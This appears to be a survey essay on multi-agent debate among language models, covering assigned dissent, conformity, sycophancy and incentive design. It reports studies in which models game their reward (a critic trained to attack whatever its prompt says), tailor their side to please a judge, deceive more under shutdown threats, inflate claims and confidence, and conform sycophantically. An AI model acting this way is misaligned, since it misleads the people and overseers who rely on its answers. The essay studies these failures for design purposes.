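Suppose half of all patches have flaws. If a critic objects to every patch, its objection gives no information about whether a patch is flawed, so the chance of a flaw stays at 50%. If a critic objects to 80% of flawed patches and 20% of sound ones, its objection raises the chance to 80%. A devil's advocate that always objects can still help through what it says, for instance by pointing to a line that is broken.

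Agents seem to give such objections little weight. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) describes pairs of different models in which one was privately told to oppose the message it was answering. The other model then reported leaning towards disagreement in 76.0% of cases but changed its answer in only 7.7%, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

### Balanced starting stances

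A stance can also be a starting point that the agent may abandon. Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to checking summaries in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. Models often miss errors because the summary reads smoothly, but Koupaee and colleagues noticed that a model could find errors it would otherwise have missed if they told it the summary was unfaithful.

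MADISSE uses four agents to debate whether a summary is faithful. Two are assigned the initial view that it is, and two the view that it is not, whatever they would have said unprompted. They argue for up to three rounds. The later prompts leave out the assigned stance, so an agent can change sides. If all four agree, the debate ends. Otherwise, a panel of further agents reads the arguments and votes.

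Koupaee and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to run the same debate with and without the starting stances. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the separate accuracies on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so a system that called every summary faithful would score 50%.

| Source of the summaries | Self-consistency | Debate without starting stances | Debate with starting stances |
|---|---|---|---|
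| MeetingBank (council meetings) | 69.1% | 69.1% | 75.1% |
| MediaSum (interviews) | 61.1% | 63.1% | 66.6% |
| CNN (news) | 62.6% | 60.3% | 66.9% |
| XSum (news) | 68.9% | 70.2% | 75.1% |

Debate was about as good as self-consistency without the stances and gained between 3.5 and 6.6 points with them. This is better evidence for assigned positions than most studies offer, because the model, the number of agents and the limit on rounds stayed the same. However, the debates with opposing stances probably used more computation, because agents that start out agreeing can stop early.

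With the assigned stances, MADISSE caught more of the real errors but also raised more false alarms about sound summaries, as one would expect if half the agents begin by looking for errors.

Some of the disputes had no right answer. One summary said that Angela Merkel had spoken "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This can mean that Trump commented on both subjects, which the source did not support, or that Merkel spoke after Brexit and after Trump's comments on climate change, which the source did support. The opposing labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are therefore each correct on one reading.

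Koupaee and colleagues used the debates to find such cases. One method marked a summary as ambiguous if no agent had changed its starting stance after three rounds, and its balanced accuracy was 66.1%. Another gave a model the arguments and a list of types of ambiguity, and reached 71.4%. Asking one model the same question 41 times and looking for a near-even split in its answers reached only 52.0%, barely above chance. Debates can therefore be used to detect badly put questions, provided that the final verdict allows for that answer.

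### Letting the agents switch, choose or agree

Agents can also switch sides partway through a debate. Motger and colleagues describe a fake-news detector, Courtroom-FND, in which prosecution and defence switch sides between rounds. An agent that has just argued that a story is fake must then argue that it is genuine. Each side benefits from both agents' ideas, which should matter if one is the better debater. But each agent has to attack a case it made earlier. If it can still read that case, it may repeat itself or attack its own points only weakly, and the judge can't hold either agent to anything it said. Many experiments avoid this by switching sides between separate debates, so that no agent has to contradict itself within a debate.

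In 2024, Kenton and colleagues introduced open debate, in which one debater chooses which answer to defend and the other must take the opposite side. They wanted to know whether a model can persuade a weaker judge of an answer it already considers correct, even when that answer is wrong. The first debater is free to argue for what it thinks, but if it chooses correctly, its opponent has to defend a wrong answer.

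The least restrictive arrangement lets the critic agree with the proposed solution, as Elasky and colleagues did for programming problems. The two agents then hold opposed positions only when the critic objects. When it agrees, nobody has made a case against the solution, and the judge can't tell whether the solution is sound or the critic missed a flaw. The critic may even have noticed a flaw and agreed anyway. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that in three of four models, agents that gave in to a majority still internally represented their original premise.

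### Is a forced case better than none?

The main argument for forced stances is that they guarantee the judge a counter-case to consider, even if the judge then rejects it as weak. MADISSE supports this argument, since the same model found more errors when half its copies had to start by claiming there was an error.

The drawback of assigning positions is that an agent may have to defend a claim it judges to be false. The judge then has to separate honest objections from manufactured ones, and a skilled debater may make them hard to tell apart. Debate as Irving and colleagues conceived it relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In a domain where that fails, forcing one side to argue for a falsehood only adds confusion. A critic that is free to choose its position avoids this problem, but it may concede too easily.

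Suppose a cautious critic objects to 30% of flawed patches and 5% of sound ones. If half of all patches are flawed, an objection raises the chance that a patch is flawed from 50% to 86%, so it deserves close attention. But the critic misses 70% of the flawed patches. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed flaw does compared with the effort of reading false objections. For payment code, I expect most designers would rather read false objections than miss flaws, while a system that sorts thousands of routine summaries may not have the capacity to handle them.

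Much of the disagreement depends on whether listeners respond differently to an opponent who doesn't believe their own position, and whether such an opponent argues worse. Both questions are empirical, and psychologists have studied the first in people for decades.

### Sincere and assigned dissent in people

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints. Businesses later adopted the idea to stop groups from agreeing too soon. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that it worked and began testing it in 1998.

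Nemeth describes the first experiment in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018). Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed an injury claim by computer. They had to agree on compensation, in steps of $75,000, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant then saw scripted messages that seemed to come from the other three. In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In another, one of them sincerely argued for a high award. In the last, the same person made the same arguments, but the experimenter had supposedly asked that person to play devil's advocate.

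Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. A devil's advocate is meant to make people question their original view, but the participants who had faced one mostly thought of further reasons for it.

Perhaps the participants assumed that the advocate didn't mean it. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, checked this by comparing a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate really agreed with the majority and that another held the view they argued, but didn't know the third's opinion. In every condition, an accomplice typed the same comments over eight rounds of discussion about a management problem. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

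The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three devil's advocates, whose effects did not differ significantly from one another. One of the advocates held the same view as the sincere dissenter and said the same words, and the group knew that the advocate held that view. The only difference was that somebody had asked the advocate to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because there is no point in trying to change a role-player's mind.

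Later research was more favorable to the devil's advocate but still found real disagreement more effective. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reviewed their experiments on how groups look for information. Groups tend to seek material that supports what they already prefer, and a devil's advocate reduced this bias, though less than real disagreement did. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, in which real disagreement again protected against this bias better than a devil's advocate did.

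Real disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate can also work together. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) found in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* that the habit of putting more money into a failing choice declined in groups that had both mixed opinions and a devil's advocate.

It may also matter whether the opponent only criticises or must also offer an alternative. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans than groups that had to consider a counter-proposal.

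In both of Nemeth's experiments the arguments were identical, so the difference came entirely from the listeners. The results therefore apply most directly to a person who reads a debate and knows that the designer assigned the sides. None of these experiments used a language model as the listener.

An openly artificial opponent can still make people reconsider. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) had 45 design students plan a website for reporting potholes and similar problems. Some students received objections that they knew came from an AI agent speaking for affected groups. They reported more reconsideration and improved their proposals more than students who only reviewed their own work. Written instructions for thinking through such conflicts also had both benefits, but students with the agent came up with more new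 ideas and dropped more old ones. The study didn't compare the agent with a sincere human critic, so it doesn't contradict Nemeth's ranking.

An insincere opponent may also argue worse. Han and Martelaro cite research in which people who had to play devil's advocate made superficial arguments when they didn't believe them, and risked becoming unpopular. Business Standard's *Book Extract* adds that an appointed advocate has little to gain from pressing hard. Unpopularity and weak incentives may not be problems for a language model, because it has no friendships to protect and a designer can reward it for winning.

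Being made to argue a position can also help the one arguing it. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about an investment firm whose staff spend several days writing a memo on why a decision they have already made is wrong. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to real dissent without a dissenter. The starting stances in MADISSE are a little like that memo, since an agent has to argue against a summary before it may accept it.

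### What happens when models argue against their own answers

Carro and colleagues tested the question of quality directly, with o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as debaters and the less capable Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The debate questions had no official answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The rest were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

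Before any debate, Carro and colleagues asked each model 300 questions five times each and took its most common answer to each question as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded every question on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. "Belief" here means a stable answer, and they call this measure relatively weak.

#### Choosing a side to please the judge

Each model next had to choose a side to defend. Its prompt set the goal of convincing the judge, and described a judge who seemed likely to favour the opposite of the model's belief. For example, a model that put duty before revenge was told that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. The actual judge had no such character and was instructed to be objective.

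All four models switched sides far more often when the prompt included this description (p < 0.0001). Without it, they rarely departed from their earlier answers. Claude and Gemini switched more in consultancy, where they had no opponent, and the two OpenAI models switched more in debate.

In open debate, a debater's choice of side is supposed to show which answer it considers correct. But if the prompt also tells the debater to win and describes the judge, the choice may only show what it expects the judge to like. Kenton and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the model only the question. It would be safer still to ask for the model's answer in a separate conversation, before it knows there will be a debate.

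#### More persuasive, but less well argued

In the main debates, both models wrote each round's argument at the same time, three rounds in all, at about 200 words a turn. Every pair of models debated every question twice, exchanging sides, and the judge read each debate in both orders. Carro and colleagues turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first wins is

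P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The ratings were 110.7 for o3, 12.9 for Claude, −35.3 for GPT-4o and −88.3 for Gemini. The 199-point gap between o3 and Gemini predicts that o3 would win 76% of their debates, and it won 80%.

The researchers then rated each model twice, once for debates in which it defended its belief and once for debates in which it argued against that belief. All four rated higher when defending their belief. They also won more often that way in consultancy, whether they had chosen the side or the researchers had assigned it.

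However, GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments that models wrote against their own beliefs for relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against, without being told which was which. It picked the argument against the model's belief as the less aggressive one only 46.38% of the time, so these arguments were also slightly more combative.

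Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort, which often leads people to tell longer and more elaborate stories, and that a reader may mistake elaboration for quality. They add that nobody knows whether this applies to AI. A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve lying, is that a hard case needs more argument than an easy one, so a model on the harder side may bring more evidence and engage more closely with its opponent but still lose.

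Suppose the question is whether a judge should accept a bribe, and the debate's judge starts out thinking "no" is four times as likely to be right as "yes". A decent argument for "no" doubles those odds, and a better argument for "yes" divides them by three. The final odds are 4 × 2 / 3, or about 2.7 to 1 (a 73% chance of "no"), so "no" wins even though the argument for "yes" shifted the odds more.

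The judge's behaviour fits this account. On average, 84.5% of its 24 verdicts on each question favoured the same side, although every model had argued for both sides. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its verdicts.

This also weakens the first finding. The real questions included the one about bribery and others about whether to lie about one's professional certificates or mock a stranger's height. The debaters probably agreed with each other and with the judge about many of these. If so, a model that defended its belief was also defending the side that was easier to win. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it can't separate the effect of believing a claim from the effect of having the better case. That would require two models with opposite beliefs, each defending the same side against the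 same opponent. Both would then need to defend the other side too, in case one is simply the better debater.

Carro and colleagues read their result as support for the idea that lies are harder to defend than to refute, but the support is weak because the questions had no established answers and the winning side may have won for other reasons. The quality ratings are more useful to a designer. People often argue half-heartedly for a side they disagree with, but the ratings suggest that models don't. They also show why a judge shouldn't reward polish, because the better-written argument was more often for the side the model disagreed with.

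#### Speaking second

Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which the second debater could read the first one's argument before replying in the same round. The second debater therefore had an extra chance to attack, and the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates. If order made no difference, the second debater would win about 145 of them, and would rarely win more than 162 by chance. In five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini, the second debater won far more often than chance would explain.

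Speaking order may not be the only reason the second speaker won more often. In these debates, the first speaker chose its side after reading about a judge who seemed to disagree with its belief. It often switched sides to please that judge, which left its opponent with the side that the real judge may have preferred. The second speaker could then have had an advantage even without the last word. Carro and colleagues argue that exchanging roles rules out such effects, but they also note that when two models chose opposite sides, each kept the same side in the repeat debate.

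A designer can avoid the problem by having both agents write at the same time and showing each the other's argument only in the next round. Where the agents must take turns, as when a critic responds to a finished patch, the designer can let the proposer reply last.

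## Measuring whether agents hold to their opposition

An agent told to oppose another may write a page of objections while giving the same answer as its opponent, give in after one message, or never take up the role. The transcript often doesn't make clear which of these happened, so a designer has to measure the agent's arguments separately from its answers.

### Five measurements of the same debate

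In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Chen Qian compared the two using 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each question has a fixed list of options and no correct answer. One group had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another had three different GPT-5.6 models, and a mixed group had Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. The members debated in pairs and in threes.

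Each member first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph to support it. It then replied to messages from the others. With each reply, it privately recorded how far it agreed with the message, which option it now preferred and why. Qian assigned each turn a friendly, neutral or hostile tone. The friendly instruction told the member to look for common ground and concede readily. The hostile one told it to attack every position, including its own, and to agree only if convinced after trying hard to refute the other side.

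Tone had a large effect on the agreement that members reported. These are the figures for pairs:

| Group | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning disagreement, hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 12.0% |
| One family of models | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 23.0% |
| Mixed families | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 43.7% |

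In groups of two or three agents, the rate of strong agreement ranged from 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly instructions and from 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. But agents reported strong disagreement in only nine of 7,797 replies. Among copies of one model, hostile instructions mostly turned strong agreement into agreement with reservations.

A member might report disagreement and still write an agreeable reply. To check for this, Qian had Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belonged to none of the groups, rate a sample of replies. Gemini received the message and the reply but not the tone instruction or the member's own label. Its rating matched the label in 81.8% to 92.2% of cases, depending on the group, so the replies usually expressed the disagreement that members reported. The match was weaker for qualified agreement, where Gemini rated about a quarter of those replies as strong agreement.

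Answers changed much less than the text did. In the pairs, members switched options in only 4.1% to 5.2% of turns. Most switches came when a member received an objection and reported strong agreement with it. Members in that situation always switched in the two GPT groups and switched 55% of the time in the mixed group. Members who kept disagreeing after an objection switched at most 3.1% of the time.

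An agent could also become less certain without changing its answer. For Qwen and Inkling, Qian could read the probability the model assigned to each option. The probability of the option a member already held stayed high, rising on average from 92.1% to 95.5% between one turn and the next for Qwen, and from 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling. Even after an objection, it rose by 3.0 points for Qwen and fell by only 1.3 points for Inkling.

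A more sensitive test asked each model how far it still agreed with its own earlier paragraph, on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). If p(k) is the probability the model gives to rating k, its expected rating is

μ = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 7·p(7)

Qian calculated μ once after the peer's real argument and once after neutral filler of about the same length, made by repeating a sentence about a moderator noting the time. The difference between the two ratings measures the effect of the argument's content. When both members were leaning towards disagreement, Qwen's rating was 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's fell only from 6.97 to 6.84. A good objection could therefore lower Qwen's satisfaction rating for its reasons, but Qwen kept its conclusion.

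The last measurement compared each member's first answer with its final one. The two matched in 92.2% to 96.6% of cases, depending on the group.

Answers were just as stable in the trial of forced opposition described in the previous section. Qian reran selected turns from the mixed pairs' debates and compared each forced reply with the original. While 52.3% of the originals strongly agreed with the message, all of the forced replies disagreed, 26.7% of them strongly. The share of recipients' replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but this produced only about four more changes of answer in 300 cases.

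### Was the opposition empty?

These results may mean that the agents argued only because a prompt told them to, and that almost no answers depended on the argument. A designer who judged the debates by how much the agents disagreed would have thought the hostile debates much more productive than they were.

The other possible explanation is that the agents had no good reason to change. Even with no tone instruction, members strongly agreed with most of the messages they received, so many pairs probably began with the same answer. In the debate about university education, Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the claim that it matters more for boys than for girls at the start. Under hostile instructions, Terra could only dispute Inkling's reasons, for instance by denying that university is a fundamental human right. Forcing them to take opposite sides would have required one to defend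 the claim, and switching sides in response would hardly have made the other a better debater.

In the pairs, members seldom switched options, mainly because few messages leaned towards disagreement. Members who received such a message switched about one time in five in the GPT groups and one time in nine in the mixed group. In one case, Terra had answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue". Inkling pointed out that people usually take the survey question to be about whether same-sex relationships are acceptable, and Terra changed its answer to "morally acceptable". Qian concludes that agents change their minds when they hear something missing from their own reasoning, which is rare if they all have the same information. Giving them different documents or tools may therefore work better than telling them to disagree.

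However, agents may hold to their positions partly because the record of the debate includes their own earlier answers. When Qwen was given only the question, it assigned its chosen option a probability of 45.9%. By its next turn, when the record included its own answer, the probability had risen to 93.0%. For Inkling, it rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Qian attributes the increase to having stated an answer, not to the debate.

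Whether an unchanged answer is a problem depends on the purpose of the debate. If the debaters are arguing before a judge, the designer may want both to keep their positions. In peer debate, it is a failure if neither debater changes their answer when one of them is wrong. Opinion questions can't reveal this failure because neither answer is wrong.

### When agents give in to each other

Sycophancy is a tendency to agree too readily, usually with a user. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to debates between models, where an agent may put harmony ahead of its assigned role. Kasprova and colleagues (2026) have since studied how sycophancy spreads from one agent to another.

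Yao and colleagues used questions with known answers and looked at those on which the agents began by disagreeing and at least one was right. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of these questions on which the debate failed to reach the right answer unanimously:

collapse rate = 1 − (questions that end with every agent right) / (questions that start with a disagreement and at least one agent right)

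The rate was 86.4% for two copies of Llama-3.3-70B on everyday reasoning questions. It was 81.7% for two copies of Qwen3-32B and 43.4% for three.

The name is misleading because the rate also counts debates in which one agent is right, the other is wrong and neither changes its answer. These stalemates also complicate the comparison with judged debates. Adding a judge to the Qwen pair lowered the rate from 81.7% to 41.3%, but a judge has to choose an answer, so the judged debates could not end in a stalemate.

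A second measure records how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, which is closer to what a designer needs. Yao and colleagues compared it with a sycophancy score from GPT-5-mini, which read the debates and rated how far each agent echoed the others without reasoning for itself. Across the groups they tested, the two measures had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation is partly built in, because they prompted GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match the others, and this includes agents that drop a correct answer for a peer's wrong one.

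The researchers also tried to control sycophancy through eight personas, ranging from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently to a "peacemaker" who agrees even at the expense of accuracy. Two Qwen peacemakers had the lowest accuracy of any Qwen pair, 81.98%. Yao and colleagues recommend combining a troublemaker with a peacemaker, but the evidence is weak. The best of 45 Qwen pairings scored 83.87%, compared with 83.62% without these personas. A gain that small could easily be due to chance. When Qwen debated Llama on the same questions, two troublemakers did best. Avoiding pairs of very agreeable agents seems sensible, but the experiment doesn't establish which mixture is best.

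### Separating influence from second thoughts

When an agent changes its answer after reading a peer's message, the message may not be the cause, because models often change their answers when somebody simply asks again.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured whether five copies of GPT-4o kept their answers after disagreeing. The copies answered 4,900 academic multiple-choice questions separately, and the researchers analysed 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then answered these again under three conditions, always starting from its original answer. In the first it reconsidered alone, in the second it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

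Copies that reconsidered alone changed their answers 37.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% when they saw the others' answers and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning. The first condition is needed as a baseline because peer pressure does not explain all the changes. More than half of the copies that changed after seeing the others' answers also changed when they reconsidered the same question alone.

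To isolate peer influence, Hao and colleagues looked only at the 3,277 cases in which a copy had kept its answer when reconsidering alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), the copy adopted a peer's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. The change corrected an error in 349 cases, introduced one in 295, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316. Conformity therefore corrected slightly more errors than it introduced, and a designer who counts every concession as a failure would count those corrections as failures too.

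Whether conformity helps depends largely on whether anyone in the group is right. Among copies that gave a wrong answer and kept it when alone, about half had no peer with the correct answer. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues gave a copy four peers and varied how many were right. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

How often a model changes its answer without a peer depends on the model and the prompt, so the control has to use the same model and wording as the debate. On the academic questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer without a peer in 11.9% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74.1%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

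The form of a message can matter as well as its content. Hao and colleagues told a model that a peer had chosen a particular wrong answer, and varied the text that came with it:

| What the peer's message contained | GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
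| General text that did not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so its high rates aren't typical and it may not be the most easily misled of the three models. The differences within each column are more useful. Text that merely resembled an argument made GPT-4o more likely to accept the answer and DeepSeek less likely to. A specific false explanation was the most persuasive message for all three.

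### Controlling who reads whom

A general instruction to think independently can reduce conformity, but it protects errors along with correct answers. Hao and colleagues predicted which copies were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and gave the top fifth a prompt that encouraged independence. Harmful switches in this group fell by 1.4 points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve. When the researchers used the answer key to select only copies that had started out right, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points in the group at highest risk. In practice, nobody has the answer key needed to make that selection.

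Another approach is to control which messages each agent sees. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller that measures how similar the agents' answers and reasoning are, then selects which agents' messages each agent will read in the next round. A second controller adjusts the randomness of each agent's replies. Training rewards both controllers when the group's final answer is correct and leaves the language models unchanged.

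The experiments used three copies of Qwen3-8B and four sets of maths and general questions. The harmful rate is how often an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong majority, and the helpful rate is how often an agent with a wrong answer accepted a right majority. Across the four sets, the harmful rate was 22.5% to 51.4% in ordinary debate and 12.5% to 18.3% with the controllers. The helpful rate was 65.2% to 79.3% in ordinary debate and 82.5% to 94.5% with the controllers. On competition maths problems, accuracy was 85.0% with the controllers, compared with 76.3% for ordinary debate and 75.8% for a vote among sixteen answers.

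In one debate that shows how the method can work, three agents discussed how many loops a physics diagram contained. One correctly said three, and the other two said six. For the next round, the controller let the two wrong agents read the correct agent's message but hid their messages from it. One of them found its mistake, and the other did so a round later.

The controller received only how similar the responses were and which agent had written each one, not which agent was right. It had presumably learned from the training questions which patterns of agreement tend to go with mistakes. This would explain how Wu and colleagues reduced harmful conformity without also reducing corrections, which the prompt for independence could not do. The controllers also helped on subjects they weren't trained on, though less. With GPT-4o-mini on graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 40.0% in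 ordinary debate, 45.0% with controllers trained on school maths and 48.0% with controllers trained on science questions.

### Adversarial personas that never oppose anything

Some agents fail before anyone puts pressure on them. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), models drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played every part: a neutral secretary, five debaters (including a Libertarian and a Pragmatist) and, in half of the sessions, an authoritarian called the Hegemon. The debaters proposed articles without seeing one another's, commented on the pooled proposals and made final arguments. The secretary then wrote a draft, and the debaters voted on each provision.

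Ricaud and Galushko ran six families of models. In two of them, Mistral and Elephant, the Hegemon voted for every provision in every session, while the Hegemon played by a Z-AI model voted against 93.9% of provisions. Votes come at the end, so they can't show whether the two agreeable Hegemons gave in during the debate or had never been opposed. The researchers therefore examined the articles these Hegemons had proposed at the start, before reading anyone else's. Those articles were indistinguishable from the cooperative debaters' proposals, so the persona had failed from the beginning.

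Mistral and Elephant seem to rarely vote against anything, whichever debater they play, so the Hegemon's description may not have been the main problem. The Libertarian voted against 37.2% of provisions when Gemini played it, but only 3% with Mistral and none with Elephant. The sample is small, with four Hegemon sessions for Mistral and two for Elephant. Both models were run in April 2026, so newer models may behave differently.

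Even the Hegemons that did object had no visible effect on the constitutions, which covered the same mix of themes with and without a Hegemon, because under majority rule one vote among six could not defeat a provision. An agent can therefore keep to its role without affecting the outcome. For dissent to have an effect, the rules have to provide for it, for instance by requiring the secretary to answer each objection before finishing the draft.

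### Checking a role before use

A designer can check for all of these failures in a short trial before using a role. The trial should use questions with known answers where possible, so that the designer can tell a correction from a new mistake.

1. **Record private answers first.** Ask each agent for its answer several times, in separate conversations, before it reads its role or anyone's arguments. The repeats show how often it changes its answer without any influence. Keep these answers out of the debate, since an agent that can see its earlier answer may stick to it for that reason alone. Then give the agent its role and read its opening statement before it sees any other message. If an attacker opens by praising the payment code, the role has failed already.

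2. **Compare the text with the position.** After each turn, ask the agent for its current answer in a side conversation that the debate does not include. Have a different model read the agent's message, without the role instructions, and say which side it supports. In judged debate, the text should support the assigned side throughout, whatever the agent answers privately. In peer debate, the private answers should sometimes change, and more often from wrong to right than the reverse. If the agents argue fiercely but gave the same private answer from the start, they need a different question or assigned positions. Use the agents' own messages and votes for this check, because the secretaries in the constitution experiment reported some votes wrongly.

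3. **Rerun the turn with neutral filler.** Replace the opponent's argument with text of the same length that has nothing to do with the question, and leave everything else as it was. Suppose the defender of the payment code gives up its position in 30 of 100 runs after a real objection and in 22 of 100 after filler. What the objection said then accounts for only about eight of the 30 changes. *The Cost of Consensus* notes that earlier studies of sycophancy between agents lacked a control of this kind. It is also worth running a version in which the opponent gives its verdict but no reasons. If the defender gives in just as often to the bare verdict, it is responding to the fact that somebody disagrees and not to the argument.

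## What each role is rewarded for

A prompt can promise a debater a point for beating its opponent. The promise may affect what the model writes next, because it is part of the text the model reads, but the model itself is the same whether it wins or loses. During training, however, a program scores the result of each debate and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

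When an agent's prompt and reward conflict, its behavior can follow the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave a critic a prompt that called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions, but they rewarded it when the judge rejected a solution. After training, it attacked solutions just as a critic with an openly adversarial prompt did.

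### What a stated incentive can do

Encouragement alone seems to do little. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), agents whose prompt described their bonus and continued employment as dependent on success had a success rate 3.3 points lower than with a neutral prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Sending the most valuable tasks to a more expensive model raised the success rate by at least 10 points.

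A stated rule with definite consequences has more effect. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had pairs of agents divide 100 tokens in proportion to how much each said it valued them. Agents could gain by exaggerating, and the size of the penalty for exaggeration affected their honesty more than task difficulty or the wording of their instructions did. The agents were also told about the penalty in text, but it changed which move scored best.

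Agents don't always follow the payoffs, though. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents chose posts to earn points, and one class of posts carried a stated risk of removal. A rule that threatened agents with elimination raised the share of risky choices from 29.6% to 38.8%, even when it was worded calmly. Aggressive wording added only two percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When the researchers raised the risk of removal to 50%, the risky posts earned less than the others (504 points per decision against 3,076), but agents chose them no less often.

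A stated incentive can also make agents less honest. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) told agents that their payoff depended on being selected, while keeping their answers and evidence fixed. Their stated confidence rose by 0.218 on average. In *Lying to Win* (2026), telling models what counted as losing a game produced almost no deception, but a threat of shutdown raised the deception rate to 26.7% in one model and 42.0% in another.

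### Threatening debaters with elimination

*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested such a threat in a debate among four leading models of the time: Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In each round, the models read all the earlier proposals, and then each wrote a new one simultaneously. They had no personas or assigned sides. The competitive prompt described a zero-sum game with one winner and said that the loser would get nothing and disappear from the platform. It also said that completing the task came first.

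Another model rated the responses for puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), incendiary tone, aggressiveness and sycophancy, which together make up the over-competition score below. The factuality score is the average rating of a response's claims after a web search, with partly true claims getting half credit.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of elimination | Threat and fair judge |
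|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard search questions: over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Research proposals: over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

The threat did the most damage on the open-ended tasks. Puffery increased most, and the essays drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%. The evidence that the threat harmed accuracy on factual questions is weaker. A group of ten models under threat scored 0.23, almost the same as four models without the threat.

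The fair judge commented on each proposal's correctness, clarity and novelty after every round. Its comments reduced the competitive behaviour on all three tasks and recovered some of the lost factuality, but they halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the models converge and discouraged the speculative answers that a hard search needs. The main comparison doesn't include an ordinary debate with the same judge, so it can't separate the effect of restraining competition from that of giving good advice.

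The models became more sycophantic when the judge favoured some of them regardless of what they wrote. Ma and colleagues also let the models vote for the worst proposal. This reduced over-competition too, but models increasingly criticised rivals to protect themselves as the rounds went on.

The competitive prompt announced a single winner, an evaluator and a punishment together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. The results of *MemeEconomy* suggest it was the punishment.

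### Prompts to win, agree or collaborate

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, compared three kinds of prompt on a more practical task, finding errors in GPT-4's responses. Some debaters had to win over a judge, some had to reach agreement, and some had to supply evidence the other had missed and concede correct points. The score combines precision P, the share of reported errors that are real, with recall R, the share of real errors that the system reports:

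F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

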